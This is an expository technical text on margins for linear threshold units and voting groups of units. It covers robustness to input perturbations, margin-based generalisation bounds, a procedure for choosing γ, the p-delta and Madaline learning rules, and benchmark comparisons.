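If the classes overlap, no boundary classifies every example correctly, and a wider margin may move the boundary away from the most accurate one. Suppose a unit has one input, and 90% of examples are negative and 10% are positive. The negative inputs are centred on −1 and the positive inputs on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate threshold is 1.10, where inputs from the two classes are equally common. If an adversary can shift the input by ε, the best threshold becomes 1.10/(1 − ε).

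| ε | Best threshold under attack | Clean error | Error under attack | Error under attack with threshold 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 0.2 | 1.37 | 7.2% | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 8.9% | 9.9% | 12.2% |

Clean error is lowest at a threshold of 1.10 and changes slowly nearby, so it hardly rises for small ε, even though the threshold moves by about 1.1ε. At ε = 0.5, the unit detects only 12% of the positive examples, compared with 46% at the most accurate threshold. This serious loss is hard to see in the overall error rate.

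In October 2026, Morris, Murray and Stinson proved general limits on how far the boundary can move, in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*. If the most accurate boundary is smooth, the adversarially trained one stays within a constant times ε of it. If the most accurate boundary has corners, the distance can grow like √ε, which is much larger than ε when ε is small. Both rates hold in any number of dimensions and are the best possible. The proof assumes that the balance between the classes changes at a definite rate across the boundary, because otherwise a slight push could move the boundary a long way.

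The theorem applies to classifiers that can draw a boundary of any shape, so its guarantee does not extend to a linear unit. The version for finite training sets also needs enormous amounts of data, something like 10²⁰ examples for a smooth boundary with ten inputs and ε = 0.1.

When the boundary must be flat, resisting input changes can reduce accuracy on clean examples far more. Zhao describes the typical case, in which many inputs are each weakly related to the label. Suppose 100 inputs each average 0.3 times the label with a standard deviation of 1, and one further input is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. A unit that averages the 100 weak inputs errs on only 0.13% of clean examples. Shifting every input by 0.3 against the label makes it wrong half the time, and shifting by 0.6 makes it wrong 99.9% of the time. A unit that uses only the strong input errs on 5% of clean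 examples, but no shift smaller than 1 raises its error rate.

For one such problem, Nakkiran proved that as a linear classifier's clean error approaches zero, its error under attack must approach 100%. Morris and colleagues report that he attributed this to the classifier's simplicity rather than to robust training itself, and their own theorem supports that view. For models that infer a classifier from examples in their input, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training does not reduce clean accuracy in some cases but reduces it by a fixed amount in others, even with unlimited data.

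### A procedure for choosing γ

Choosing the margin starts with deciding whether the disturbance is noise or an adversary, which norm fits it, and how large it is in the units of the inputs. The next step is to find the two training inputs with opposite labels that are closest in that norm. If half the distance between them is smaller than the change the unit has to withstand, their labels are worth checking. If the labels are right, the options are to accept that some examples will be vulnerable or to look for better features.

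The expected input change also suggests a first value for γ. For an adversarial change of size up to ε, that value is ε times the dual norm of the weights. For independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each input, a Euclidean distance of 2.3σ from the decision boundary keeps the chance of flipping the output at about 1%, and 3.1σ keeps it at about 0.1%.

The next step is to train the unit with γ = 0 and with a series of values around the first guess, each double the one before. The dual norm of the weights should stay fixed throughout, or the sweep may change only their scale. With a soft margin, the parameter to sweep is C instead of γ. The p-delta rule for voting units adjusts γ automatically during training.

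To choose γ, we can plot each trained unit's clean error and flip rate on held-out data against γ. The flip rate is the share of outputs that the expected disturbance changes. We can calculate it from the held-out distances to the boundary, calculated as before but without the minus sign for examples that the unit gets wrong.

The flip rate alone is a bad guide, because a unit with a huge bias gives the same output for every input and never flips. The error rate under the disturbance is a useful addition, since it counts both the outputs that were already wrong and those the disturbance makes wrong. If one class is rare, it helps to plot this error rate separately for each class.

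As γ rises from zero, the flip rate usually falls quickly at first while clean error barely changes. The value to use is the smallest γ beyond which error under the disturbance no longer falls noticeably, unless clean error at that γ is already too high for the application. If clean error rises steeply before the flip rate is acceptable, the unit probably depends on many weak inputs, and no value of γ will fix that.

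Small differences in error or flip rate between neighbouring values of γ mean little, because a rate of 2% measured on 1,000 held-out examples has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The result of a margin rule also depends on the order of the examples, so each value of γ needs several runs with different orders. The best of many trials tends to look better than it is, so the error and flip rate for the chosen γ should be measured again on data not used to choose it.

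## Judging whether the margin holds on new inputs

Training enforces the required margin only on the training examples. On new inputs, the unit should usually give the right output, and small changes to the input should not flip that output. Either can hold without the other. If every new input lies on the correct side of the boundary but only 0.001 from it, the unit makes no errors, yet slight noise flips almost half its outputs. If a new input lies 0.5 from the boundary on the wrong side, the output is wrong and small changes do not flip it.

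Unless stated otherwise, the weights have Euclidean length 1 and the inputs have length at most 1. The functional margin ys is then the input's distance to the boundary, made negative when the output is wrong.

### Limits on the error rate

A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on the error rate on new inputs, computed from performance on the training set. It assumes that the training examples and the new inputs are drawn independently from the same source. Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved the first such bounds for margins in 1999. If all n training examples have a margin of at least γ, the error rate is very probably below a constant times ln²n/(γ²n), plus a small term for an unlucky draw. The formula does not depend on the number of features, which helps to explain why kernel machines with infinitely many features can do well on new data.

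Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) and McAllester (2003) improved the version for training sets in which some examples miss the margin. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines*, then removed one of the two logarithms and proved a lower bound that nearly matched. Larsen and Schalburg closed the remaining gap. Their theorem states that, for some constant c and with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every unit and every γ from 1/√n to 1 satisfy

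error rate ≤ L + c [ √( L · ( ln(e/L)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ) ) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ].

L is the share of training examples with a margin of γ or less. The square root term is included because L is only an estimate from a sample, and the term is zero when L is zero. The next term, ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n), accounts for choosing the weights after seeing the data. The last term accounts for the chance that the training set is unrepresentative. It is usually tiny, for example 0.0006 when δ = 1% and n = 10,000.

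When every training example meets the margin, the largest term in the bound is the one that accounts for choosing the weights. The table lists its value for γ = 0.05 in three versions of the bound.

| Year of the bound | Leading term | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | ln²n/(γ²n) | 3.4 | 0.076 |
| 2020 | ln n/(γ²n) | 0.37 | 0.0055 |
| 2025 | ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) | 0.17 | 0.0035 |

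Each number still has to be multiplied by an unspecified constant, so none of them is an error rate. They show how quickly the limit falls as the training set grows.

The 2025 theorem holds for every γ at once, so the user can choose γ after training, and a few outliers weaken the guarantee only slightly. Suppose that, among a million examples, the closest lies 0.005 from the boundary but 99.9% lie more than 0.05 away. With γ just under 0.005, the leading term is 0.17. With γ = 0.05, L is 0.001, and the limit becomes 0.001 plus about 0.005 times c.

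For a limit with explicit constants, one can use an older type of bound, which Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) restate in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*. It replaces L with the average ramp loss, which is 1 for an example on the wrong side, 0 for one with a margin of γ or more, and falls in a straight line in between. For a single unit, the bound is

error rate ≤ average ramp loss + 2/(γ√n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

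With γ = 0.05, δ = 1% and no training example short of the margin, this bound on the error rate is 45% for 10,000 examples and 4.5% for a million. Held-out data give a much tighter bound. If a unit makes no errors on 1,000 examples not used in training, its error rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Held-out data are therefore the way to measure the error rate, while the margin bounds are useful for showing what it depends on.

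### Why a margin helps

The proofs rest on counting. Suppose that training could choose from only N different units. A unit that errs on a share q of inputs gets n independent examples all right with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). The probability that any of the N units is this bad and still fits the training set is therefore at most N·e^(−qn). Setting this equal to δ gives

q = (ln N + ln(1/δ))/n.

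The fewer units there are to choose from, the more a perfect fit says about new inputs.

Real weights can take infinitely many values, but a margin lets us ignore small differences between them. By the earlier calculation for weight errors, an error shorter than γ cannot flip the output on any training example that meets the margin. With 100 weights and γ = 0.05, we can round every weight to a multiple of just under 0.01 without changing any of these outputs. With γ = 0.005, the steps must be ten times finer, so there are about 10¹⁰⁰ times as many units to count.

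This simple count still grows with the number of inputs. Grønlund and colleagues avoid that by first multiplying the inputs and the weights by a random matrix, which compresses each list to k numbers and roughly preserves the decision values. They then round the compressed weights to a grid. The logarithm of the number of grid points is proportional to k, however many inputs the unit had. Setting k to about ln n/γ² is enough to keep nearly all decision values within γ/2 of their originals. Dividing k by n gives their leading term, ln n/(γ²n).

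Larsen and Schalburg can use a smaller k, which makes the approximation coarser. The rounding then causes mistakes on more examples, but at similar rates among training examples and new inputs, so most of these mistakes cancel when they subtract one error rate from the other in the proof.

### Units that meet the margin and still err

The lower bound of Grønlund and colleagues relies on a data set in which some inputs never appear in training. A small version has 2,500 equally likely inputs, all labelled +1. Each has the value 0.71 in the first position, 0.71 in a position unique to it, and zeros elsewhere. A training set of 10,000 random draws will miss about 46 of them.

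A unit can have a weight of 0.071 on the shared position and −0.141 on each of the 46 missing inputs' own positions. Its weight vector then has a length slightly below 1. The decision value is 0.05 on every training example, which meets the margin, but −0.05 on the 46 missing inputs, so the unit misclassifies 1.8% of new inputs.

No sensible training rule would produce this unit. A support vector machine puts a positive weight on the shared position and none on positions unused in the training data, so it makes no errors here. The theorem has to allow for the bad unit because it covers every unit that meets the margin. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, prove a better bound for the support vector machine's solution, with a leading term of 1/(γ²n) and no logarithm.

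Up to a constant factor, no training rule can guarantee a bound below min(d, 1/γ²)/n, where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs and γ = 0.05, 1/γ² is 400, so the minimum is d and the margin does not affect the limit.

Hanneke and Kontorovich prove the same bound for the plain perceptron rule, provided it runs until it completes a full pass without a mistake. The γ in this bound is the widest margin the data allow, not the one the perceptron reaches. As far as these guarantees go, a perceptron that stops with a decision value of 0.001 is as accurate on new inputs as a support vector machine, up to a constant. A wide margin in the data is enough to limit errors, but small input changes can still flip the sign of the unit's decision value if its own boundary doesn't use that margin.

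### From few errors to few flips

The ramp-loss bound also yields a limit on flips. Shift the ramp to the right by ε, so that the loss is 1 for every example with a margin of ε or less and reaches 0 at γ + ε. The proof uses only the slope of the ramp, which is still 1/γ, so the price of choosing the weights stays the same. The average shifted loss on new inputs is at least the share with a margin of ε or less. On the training set, it is at most the share with a margin below γ + ε. Therefore

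share of new inputs with ys ≤ ε ≤ share of training inputs with ys < γ + ε, plus 2/(γ√n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The left side is the error rate on new inputs under the worst changes of Euclidean length ε.

Suppose all training examples lie at least 0.1 from the boundary. This distance has to cover both ε and γ, and the user must choose how to divide it between them before seeing the data. The table gives the resulting limits for δ = 1%.

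| Change to withstand (ε) | Left for γ | Limit for n = 10,000 | Limit for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 45% | 4.5% |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | none | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 0 | none | none |

The bound uses part of the training margin to cover the difference between training examples and new inputs, and only the rest counts as resistance to change. It therefore never guarantees that new inputs will withstand changes as large as the training examples can. As with errors, a held-out set gives a tighter estimate. If none of 1,000 held-out examples has a margin of ε or less, the share of new inputs with a margin that small is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

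For changes measured in the maximum norm, the number of inputs can matter again. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) derives margin bounds that depend on this number when an adversary changes the inputs, but not otherwise. Awasthi and colleagues calculate that if the weights have Euclidean length 1 and an adversary can move each of d inputs by ε, the term 2/(γ√n) grows by a factor of up to 1 + ε√d/2. With 10,000 inputs, a change of 0.0005 per input can raise the term by 2.5%, and a change of 0.02 can double it. If training limits the sum of the absolute weights instead, the increase does not depend on d. They also prove that the dependence on d is unavoidable when training limits the Euclidean length, which is another reason to match the norm of the weights to the adversary.

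### Inputs that can take any labels

A margin on the training set is no evidence about new inputs if the unit could have achieved it with any labels. For example, suppose n inputs of length 1 are all at right angles to one another, and each is randomly labeled +1 or −1. Adding up the inputs, each multiplied by its label, and dividing by √n gives a weight vector of length 1. Every example then has a margin of exactly 1/√n, because the other examples contribute nothing to its decision value. The decision value is zero on a new input at right angles to all the others.

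The theorem of Larsen and Schalburg stops applying at γ = 1/√n. There, γ²n and the leading term both equal 1, so the theorem's bound is not useful.

For any n inputs of length at most 1 with coin-toss labels, the largest average margin a unit can reach is at most 1/√n in expectation. This expected margin is called the Rademacher complexity, and it is the source of the 1/√n in the ramp-loss bound. It also provides a quick check on a trained unit. With 10,000 examples, the limit for random labels is 0.01 in expectation, so an average margin of 0.05 is evidence of a real pattern. With 100 examples, random labels alone could give an average margin of 0.1.

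One can also shuffle the labels, train again and compare the two margins. If the margin hardly shrinks, the original margin was no evidence that the unit would do well on new inputs. The margin is likely to hardly shrink when the input vectors have many more components than there are examples, because random vectors with many components are nearly at right angles to each other.

### More weights than examples

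Such units can nevertheless be accurate. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs and only 100 training examples. The centres of the two classes lie in opposite directions, each at distance 5 from the origin, and each input has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, so the input vectors have length about 100. The table shows roughly how accurate the unit with the widest margin is when some training labels are wrong.

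| Wrong training labels | Distance of every training example | Average distance of new inputs | New inputs wrong | New inputs wrong or flipped by a change of length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 11.1 | 2.2 | 1.2% | 40% |
| 10 of 100 | 10.7 | 1.7 | 4.3% | 61% |
| 50 of 100 | 10.0 | 0 | 50% | 98% |

The unit fits all 100 labels in every case, and the training distance gives little indication of how many are wrong. Divided by the length of the inputs, a distance of 11.1 gives a margin of 0.11, just above the 0.1 that random labels allow. The bounds therefore give no useful guarantee for new inputs, although the unit trained on correct labels misclassifies only 1.2% of them.

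Resistance to change carries over to new inputs much less well than accuracy does. Every training example withstands a change of length 10, yet with correct labels a change of length 2 is enough for the unit to misclassify 40% of new inputs. Each training example contributes its own noise to the weights, which pushes that example far from the boundary but does not do the same for new inputs.

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits wrong labels and still predicts well. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, proves that it occurs for the widest-margin unit with a bias if the noise vectors of different examples are nearly at right angles to each other and the class centres are far enough apart. For noise of equal strength in all directions, the distance of each centre from zero must be much larger than (d/n)^(1/4), which is 3.2 in the example. The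 proof also needs d to grow at least as fast as n³, which is far more than the 10,000 inputs here. Kondo notes that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

The evidence on robustness is less uniform. According to *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), Chen and colleagues proved in 2023 that adversarially trained linear classifiers can come close to the best possible error rate, with and without an attack, if the perturbations are moderate. But *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) shows that, even when every label is correct, the classifier with the widest margin around perturbed examples can make more errors under attack than one trained with a penalty on its weights. Both results can hold, since a near-optimal unit in one setting may still be improvable in another. When a unit has more weights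 than training examples, trying several penalty strengths and comparing the flip rates on held-out data is worthwhile, even if the unpenalised unit fits the training set perfectly.

*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution. It covers finite sets of classifiers, such as units with rounded weights, and assumes data that concentrate as Gaussian data do. If a classifier fits noisy training labels more closely than any classifier in the set could predict new ones, it needs on the order of n·d parameters to keep a large average distance to the boundary. A single unit has only one weight per input. For inputs of length about 1 and at least as many weights as examples, the paper's formula then limits the unit's average distance to the order of 1/√n, the same as in the example with inputs at right angles.

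Some new inputs are easy to flip because they really are borderline cases. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate these from failures of training. They assume Gaussian inputs of length about 1 and labels from a true linear rule, and count only changes that leave that rule's decision value the same.

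With 10,000 inputs, an unrestricted change of length 0.01 can flip 68% of a unit's outputs, whatever its weights. If the change must leave the true decision value the same, only the part of the unit's weights perpendicular to the true weights matters. The share of outputs that can be flipped then falls to 34% when the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors is 0.9, and to 11% when it is 0.99.

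More training examples per input bring the unit's weights closer to the true ones, and Vilucchio and colleagues find that this reduces the errors under both kinds of attack. Adding weights has no consistent effect. It can lower the overall error under attack while making more of the initially correct outputs vulnerable, and some of these trends reverse when the number of weights becomes extreme.

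### Inputs from a different source

All these bounds assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples. Von Berg and colleagues state that theirs give no limit on errors when the source changes.

If a drifting sensor moves each input vector by at most ε, the share of wrong outputs stays within the limit on flips for that ε, even if the drift is always in the same direction, because the derivation allows any change of that size.

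An error rate measured on held-out inputs may not hold if the mix of inputs changes. Suppose the unit from the 2,500-input example moves to a new site where only the 46 inputs missing from training occur. It gets all of them wrong, although the training margin is still 0.05 and a held-out set from the old site would still show an error rate of about 1.8%. The decision values on the new inputs are −0.05, as far from zero as those on the training examples, so their size does not reveal the errors. Measuring the error rate at the new site requires labelled examples from that site.

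## Taking a majority vote of several units

Three units taking a majority vote can give diagonally opposite corners of a square the same output and neighbouring corners different ones, which no single unit can do. Suppose the top right and bottom left corners have the label +1 and the other two have −1. Unit A outputs −1 only at the top left corner, unit B outputs −1 only at the bottom right corner, and unit C always outputs −1. At the top right and bottom left, A and B outvote C, so the result is +1. The result is −1 at the top left, where A and C outvote B, and at the bottom right, where B and C outvote A.

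Auer and colleagues call such a group a parallel perceptron; an older name is committee machine. All its units receive the same input, and each has one vote. For a yes-or-no output, the group outputs +1 if at least half of the units do. For a graded output, it subtracts the number of −1 votes from the number of +1 votes, divides by a constant ρ and limits the result to between −1 and +1. With enough units, a group can produce any assignment of outputs to binary inputs and approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired.

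### The p-delta rule

When the vote is wrong, it isn't obvious which units should change, because only the group as a whole has a label. The p-delta rule changes every unit that voted for the wrong side. It also pushes decision values away from zero when they are too close to it.

In the table, s is a unit's decision value on the input x, and ε is the error allowed in the group's output. With a yes-or-no output, "too high" means the group outputs +1 when the label is −1.

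| Group's output | Unit's decision value s | Change to the unit's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Too high by more than ε | 0 or more | −ηx |
| Too low by more than ε | below 0 | +ηx |
| Right or too low | from 0 to γ | +ημx |
| Right or too high | from −γ to 0 | −ημx |

At most one row applies to a unit at a time, and if none does, its weights stay the same. The constant μ, usually 1, sets how strongly the rule enforces the margin. After each update, the program divides every weight vector by its length. The 2002 version by Auer and colleagues instead subtracts η(‖w‖² − 1)w, which only moves the length towards 1. With η = 0.1, a vector of length 1.2 shrinks to about 1.15. The 2002 version also enforces the margin only when the vote is right.

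Suppose three units have decision values of 0.02, −0.03 and −0.2 on an input of length 1 with the label +1. The units vote two to one for −1, which is wrong. With γ = 0.05, η = 0.1 and μ = 1, the second row of the table applies to the second and third units, and the third row applies to the first. All three values rise by 0.1, to 0.12, 0.07 and −0.1, and rescaling the weights hardly changes them. The vote is now right and every value is outside the margin, so this example triggers no more corrections, even though the third unit still votes −1.

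The rule performs gradient descent on an error function without calculating any derivatives. When the group's output is too high or too low, each unit whose vote pushes it in that direction adds μγ + |s| to this function. Any other unit adds μ(γ − |s|) if |s| is below γ, and nothing otherwise. In the example, the contributions are 0.03, 0.08 and 0.25 before the update and all zero after it. The total is zero exactly when the group's output is within ε of its target and every unit's decision value is at least γ from zero.

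The error drops suddenly when the majority vote becomes correct, because the penalty for voting on the wrong side disappears. After that, a unit's contribution to the error is highest when its decision value s is 0 and falls as s moves away from 0 in either direction. Gradient descent therefore increases s if it is positive and decreases it if it is negative.

### Tuning γ during training

Auer and colleagues also describe a way to adjust γ automatically. On each example, the program counts the units that the last two rows of the table would push outwards. With M for this count, it replaces γ with

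γ + η(M_min − min(M_max, M)).

The margin grows when few units are inside it and shrinks when many are. The suggested values are M_min = ερ and M_max = 4M_min. For 100 units with ρ = 100 and ε = 0.05, M_min is 5 and M_max is 20.

If γ settles under this rule, an average of about five units per example are still inside the margin, so tuning γ does not guarantee that every unit is at least γ from its boundary. If those five units all flipped in the same direction, the graded output would change by 0.1. The tuning also doesn't account for how large the disturbances in use will be, so a tuned group still needs to be checked against them.

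According to Auer and colleagues, γ and η must have the right order of magnitude, but small changes to either matter little, and μ hardly matters. Tuning γ automatically sometimes sped up their training but did not give significantly more accurate results than fixing it at 0.05. Automatic tuning also requires more communication between the units, which makes it harder to build into an analog chip.

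### Madaline's smaller corrections

When the vote is wrong, the older rule for Madaline I, the machine that Widrow's group built in the 1960s, corrects just enough units to reverse it. It picks those with decision values nearest zero because they need the smallest weight changes. In the example with values of 0.02, −0.03 and −0.2, it would correct only the second unit. Widrow and Lehr call this the principle of minimal disturbance, which means fixing the current error while changing as little as possible of what the network has already learned.

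Under this rule, different units come to handle different parts of the problem, depending on their starting weights. In Ridgway's experiments, presenting the examples in a fixed cycle could make the weights cycle too, so Widrow and Lehr recommend a random order.

Madaline needs a central controller that compares the units' decision values. With the p-delta rule, the controller only has to broadcast whether the output is too high, too low or right, and each unit computes its own correction. The rule may change more units than necessary, but Auer and colleagues expect the margin to counteract this. A correction for x shifts a unit's decision value on another input x′ by ηx·x′, so a unit that is at least γ from zero on x′ keeps its vote if the shift is smaller than γ.

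Widrow and Lehr described a variant of the Madaline procedure that uses Mays's dead zone. It keeps making corrections as long as at least half of the units are wrong or inside the dead zone. This variant predates the work of Auer and colleagues, who believed they were the first to apply the margin idea to hidden units, meaning units whose outputs feed a later stage.

### How large a change the vote withstands

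Auer and colleagues require a margin because decision values close to zero make the group's output unstable. The degree of instability depends on how close the vote is. If 40 of 61 units vote for the right side, ten of them must flip to reverse the result, so a few values near zero do no harm. In a two-to-one vote, a flip by either unit in the majority reverses the result.

If an input is at least γ from every unit's boundary, changing it by less than γ alters no votes, so the output stays the same. For a yes-or-no output, it is enough that more than half of the units vote correctly with the input at least γ from their boundaries, because the other units cannot change the majority. The dead-zone variant of Madaline stops training once this weaker condition is met, although its γ is a distance only if the weights stay bounded.

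For changes longer than γ, the result depends on the number of flips needed and on the angles between the weight vectors. Take two units that vote +1, each with weights of length 1 and each at distance γ from its boundary, and let θ be the angle between their weight vectors w₁ and w₂. To bring both decision values to zero, a change δ must satisfy w₁·δ = −γ and w₂·δ = −γ. The shortest such change points along −(w₁ + w₂), and its length is

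γ√(2/(1 + cos θ)).

If the two weight vectors are identical, the shortest change that flips both units has length γ, the same as for one unit. The length rises to 1.41γ when the vectors are at right angles and to 2γ when they are 120 degrees apart. It grows without limit as they approach opposite directions, because moving the input directly towards one unit's boundary then moves it almost directly away from the other's.

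For k units at distance γ, where every pair of weight vectors has cosine c, the same calculation gives γ√(k/(1 + (k − 1)c)). The table lists this length as a multiple of γ.

| Cosine between weight vectors | 2 flips | 10 flips | 50 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.91 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 7.07 |

Large groups therefore gain much from voting only if their weight vectors point in very different directions. If the cosine between each pair of vectors is 0.5, even an unlimited number of units cannot raise the length above 1.41γ. The p-delta rule does nothing to widen the angles. The units start from different random weights, but they all learn from the same examples and receive the same signal, so their weight vectors may well end up close together.

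The square shows how wide angles between weights can help. With units A, B and C, each corner is 0.71 from the nearest input where the vote changes, because A and B are each 0.71 from their boundaries and one flip is enough. Replacing C with two units, D, which outputs +1 only at the top right corner, and E, which outputs +1 only at the bottom left, gives each corner three correct votes out of four. At the top right, one flip produces a tie, which counts as +1, so two flips are needed to change the result. A and B have opposite weights and cannot both flip, while A and D are at right angles, so flipping both takes a change of 1.41 × 0.71 = 1. This is half the distance to the nearest corner with the other label, and no classifier can do better for both corners. At the two corners labelled −1, however, a tie counts as an error, so they remain 0.71 from a wrong output.

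*Ensemble Methods for Robust Support Vector Machines using Integer Programming* (2022) describes a method for finding several boundaries whose majority vote is correct even on perturbed training inputs. The method generates those perturbations against the whole set of boundaries. In one two-input example, the majority vote of three boundaries classifies every perturbed input correctly, which no single boundary can do.

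### Checking a trained group

Finding the exact distance at which a vote changes can take a very long search. With 61 units in full agreement, an adversary has to flip 31, and there are about 2 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose them. A lower limit is easy to calculate. If it takes k flips to change the result, the limit is the k-th smallest distance from the input to the boundary of a unit that votes with the majority. Any input change that flips k of these units must be at least that long, in whatever norm the distances use.

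Suppose five units all vote for the right side, and the input is 0.01, 0.02, 0.08, 0.1 and 0.3 away from their boundaries. Changing the result takes three flips, so the vote withstands any change to the input shorter than 0.08, even though the input is almost on two of the boundaries. If those two units voted for the wrong side instead, one flip would change the result, but it would still take a change of at least 0.08. The guaranteed distance is the same in both cases, but the true distance is probably larger in the first, because a single change has to flip three units at once.

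Averaging the units' weights into one unit and calculating the input's distance to that unit's boundary does not give the distance at which the majority vote changes. If the decision values are 0.05, 0.05 and −0.5, the vote is +1 but the average is negative. An attack that used the average would treat the input as already misclassified and stop before changing any vote. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) similarly criticizes attacks on averaged linear classifiers and concludes that an ensemble is only as strong as its weakest weighted majority.

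### Units that vote for the wrong side

The p-delta rule also enforces the margin on units that disagree with a correct vote. Suppose the decision values are 0.02, 0.03 and −0.01 and the label is +1. The vote is correct, but all three values are inside the margin. One step with η = 0.1 changes them to about 0.12, 0.13 and −0.11. If the weight vectors are at right angles, the shortest change that reverses the vote grows from 0.02 to 0.12. But the third unit, which was 0.01 from voting correctly, is now 0.11 away. If the rule had moved it to 0.09, the vote would be unanimous and reversing it would take a change of 0.15.

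When the disturbance is random, pushing a dissenting unit's decision value further from zero can even make the majority vote wrong more often. Suppose two units have decision values of 0.05, the correct label is +1, the three units' weight vectors are at right angles, and every input carries independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02. If the third unit's value is −0.05, the vote is wrong 1.2% of the time. This falls to 0.6% if the third value is zero, where noise makes that unit vote correctly half the time, and to 0.01% if it is 0.05. A single unit at 0.05 is wrong 0.6% of the time, so a two-to-one vote in which every unit meets the margin is about twice as likely to be wrong as either correct unit alone.

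A group can only do more than a single unit if its units disagree somewhere. In the square with matching diagonal corners, each unit can be right at no more than three corners, so three units can cast at most nine right votes out of twelve. A correct majority at every corner requires eight of those votes, so at most one corner can have a unanimous vote. But the p-delta rule does not reward a larger majority, so units may still disagree even where the data would allow them to agree.

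Other methods do train for a larger lead. AdaBoost adds weighted voters one at a time, choosing each to correct the mistakes of the group so far. Schapire and colleagues found that the leads on the training examples kept growing after the training error reached zero. Colombo, Pittorino and Roveri (2024), in *Training multi-layer binary neural networks with random local binary error signals*, trained networks in which all weights and outputs are +1 or −1. A fixed random classifier combines each layer's outputs, and training requires a margin on the combined result instead of on each unit.

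A large lead in the vote does not make individual units harder to flip. For a yes-or-no vote, it therefore makes sense to train for both a lead and a margin on each unit, and to pull dissenting units towards the right side when their weighted sums are close to zero.

### Graded outputs cannot keep every margin

With a graded output, the margin requirement can conflict with accuracy. A unit that meets the margin on two inputs can give them different votes only if they are at least 2γ apart. Training inputs closer together than that get the same vote from every unit, so the group's output for them is identical even if their correct outputs differ.

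This matters most when training inputs lie close together over a wide range. Suppose a group has to learn the function f(x) = x between −1 and 1, from training inputs spaced 0.05 apart, with γ = 0.05. Each input is less than 0.1 from the next, so neighbours must receive the same output, and therefore all the inputs must. A group that meets the margin everywhere has a constant output and is wrong by at least 1 at one of the ends. The output can rise between neighbouring inputs only if γ is at most half the spacing, or 0.025. Collecting more data from the same range lowers this limit.

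This is consistent with the theorem that parallel perceptrons can approximate any continuous function, because the theorem does not require a margin. A group that approximates f(x) = x accurately has boundaries spread over the whole range, so every input is close to some of them. If 100 units, each with a weight of 1 on the input, have evenly spread boundaries, about five of the boundaries lie within 0.05 of a typical input. The automatic tuning has the same target when ρ = 100 and ε = 0.05.

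Decision values near zero matter less for a graded output than for a yes-or-no vote. With ρ = 100, one flip changes the output by only 0.02. If the input shifts by 0.05, the output also shifts by about 0.05, as the function requires. Because a graded output should change in proportion to small input changes, the right test is how far it moves under the expected disturbance, not how many units flip. A large margin keeps a unit from flipping when the input changes slightly, so the output moves in jumps when several units flip together.

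### What the experiments measured

Auer and colleagues tested the p-delta rule on eight standard two-class data sets. They used three units, γ = 0.05, μ = 1 and a step size of 1/(4√t) after t passes through the data. They ran 10-fold cross-validation ten times, each time splitting the data into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs on test data with its standard error. Madaline also had three units, and the support vector machine used a quadratic kernel.

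| Data set | Examples | p-delta | Madaline | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 683 | 96.94 ± 0.20 | 96.28 ± 0.44 | 96.87 ± 0.16 |
| Chess endgames | 3,196 | 97.25 ± 0.23 | 97.96 ± 0.18 | 99.43 ± 0.08 |
| Credit | 1,000 | 71.73 ± 0.82 | 70.51 ± 0.99 | 75.45 ± 0.75 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 73.66 ± 1.03 | 73.37 ± 1.38 | 77.32 ± 0.55 |
| Heart disease | 296 | 80.02 ± 1.19 | 78.82 ± 1.25 | 80.78 ± 1.19 |
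| Ionosphere | 351 | 84.78 ± 1.57 | 86.52 ± 1.23 | 91.20 ± 0.53 |
| Thyroid | 2,643 | 95.72 ± 0.21 | 95.73 ± 0.33 | 93.92 ± 0.16 |
| Sonar | 208 | 74.04 ± 2.96 | 78.85 ± 3.16 | 84.52 ± 1.08 |

The p-delta rule did better than Madaline on four data sets and worse on the other four. The only difference larger than two combined standard errors was on chess endgames, where Madaline did better. Averaged over all eight data sets, Madaline was right 84.8% of the time and the p-delta rule 84.3%. The support vector machine beat the p-delta rule on six data sets, and a small network with three smooth hidden units beat it on seven. Auer and colleagues call their rule's performance comparable with that of the other methods. That is fair for about half of the data sets, given how little communication the rule needs, but on sonar the rule was more than ten percentage points behind the support vector machine.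 On the credit data, it was less than two points better than always predicting the more common class.

These results give almost no information about the margin. Auer and colleagues report no run with γ = 0 and no test on perturbed inputs. The comparison with Madaline does not isolate the effect of the margin, because the two rules also differ in which units they correct. A direct test would train the same group with γ = 0 and γ = 0.05 from the same starting weights, add disturbances of known size to the test inputs, and compare how often the vote changes.

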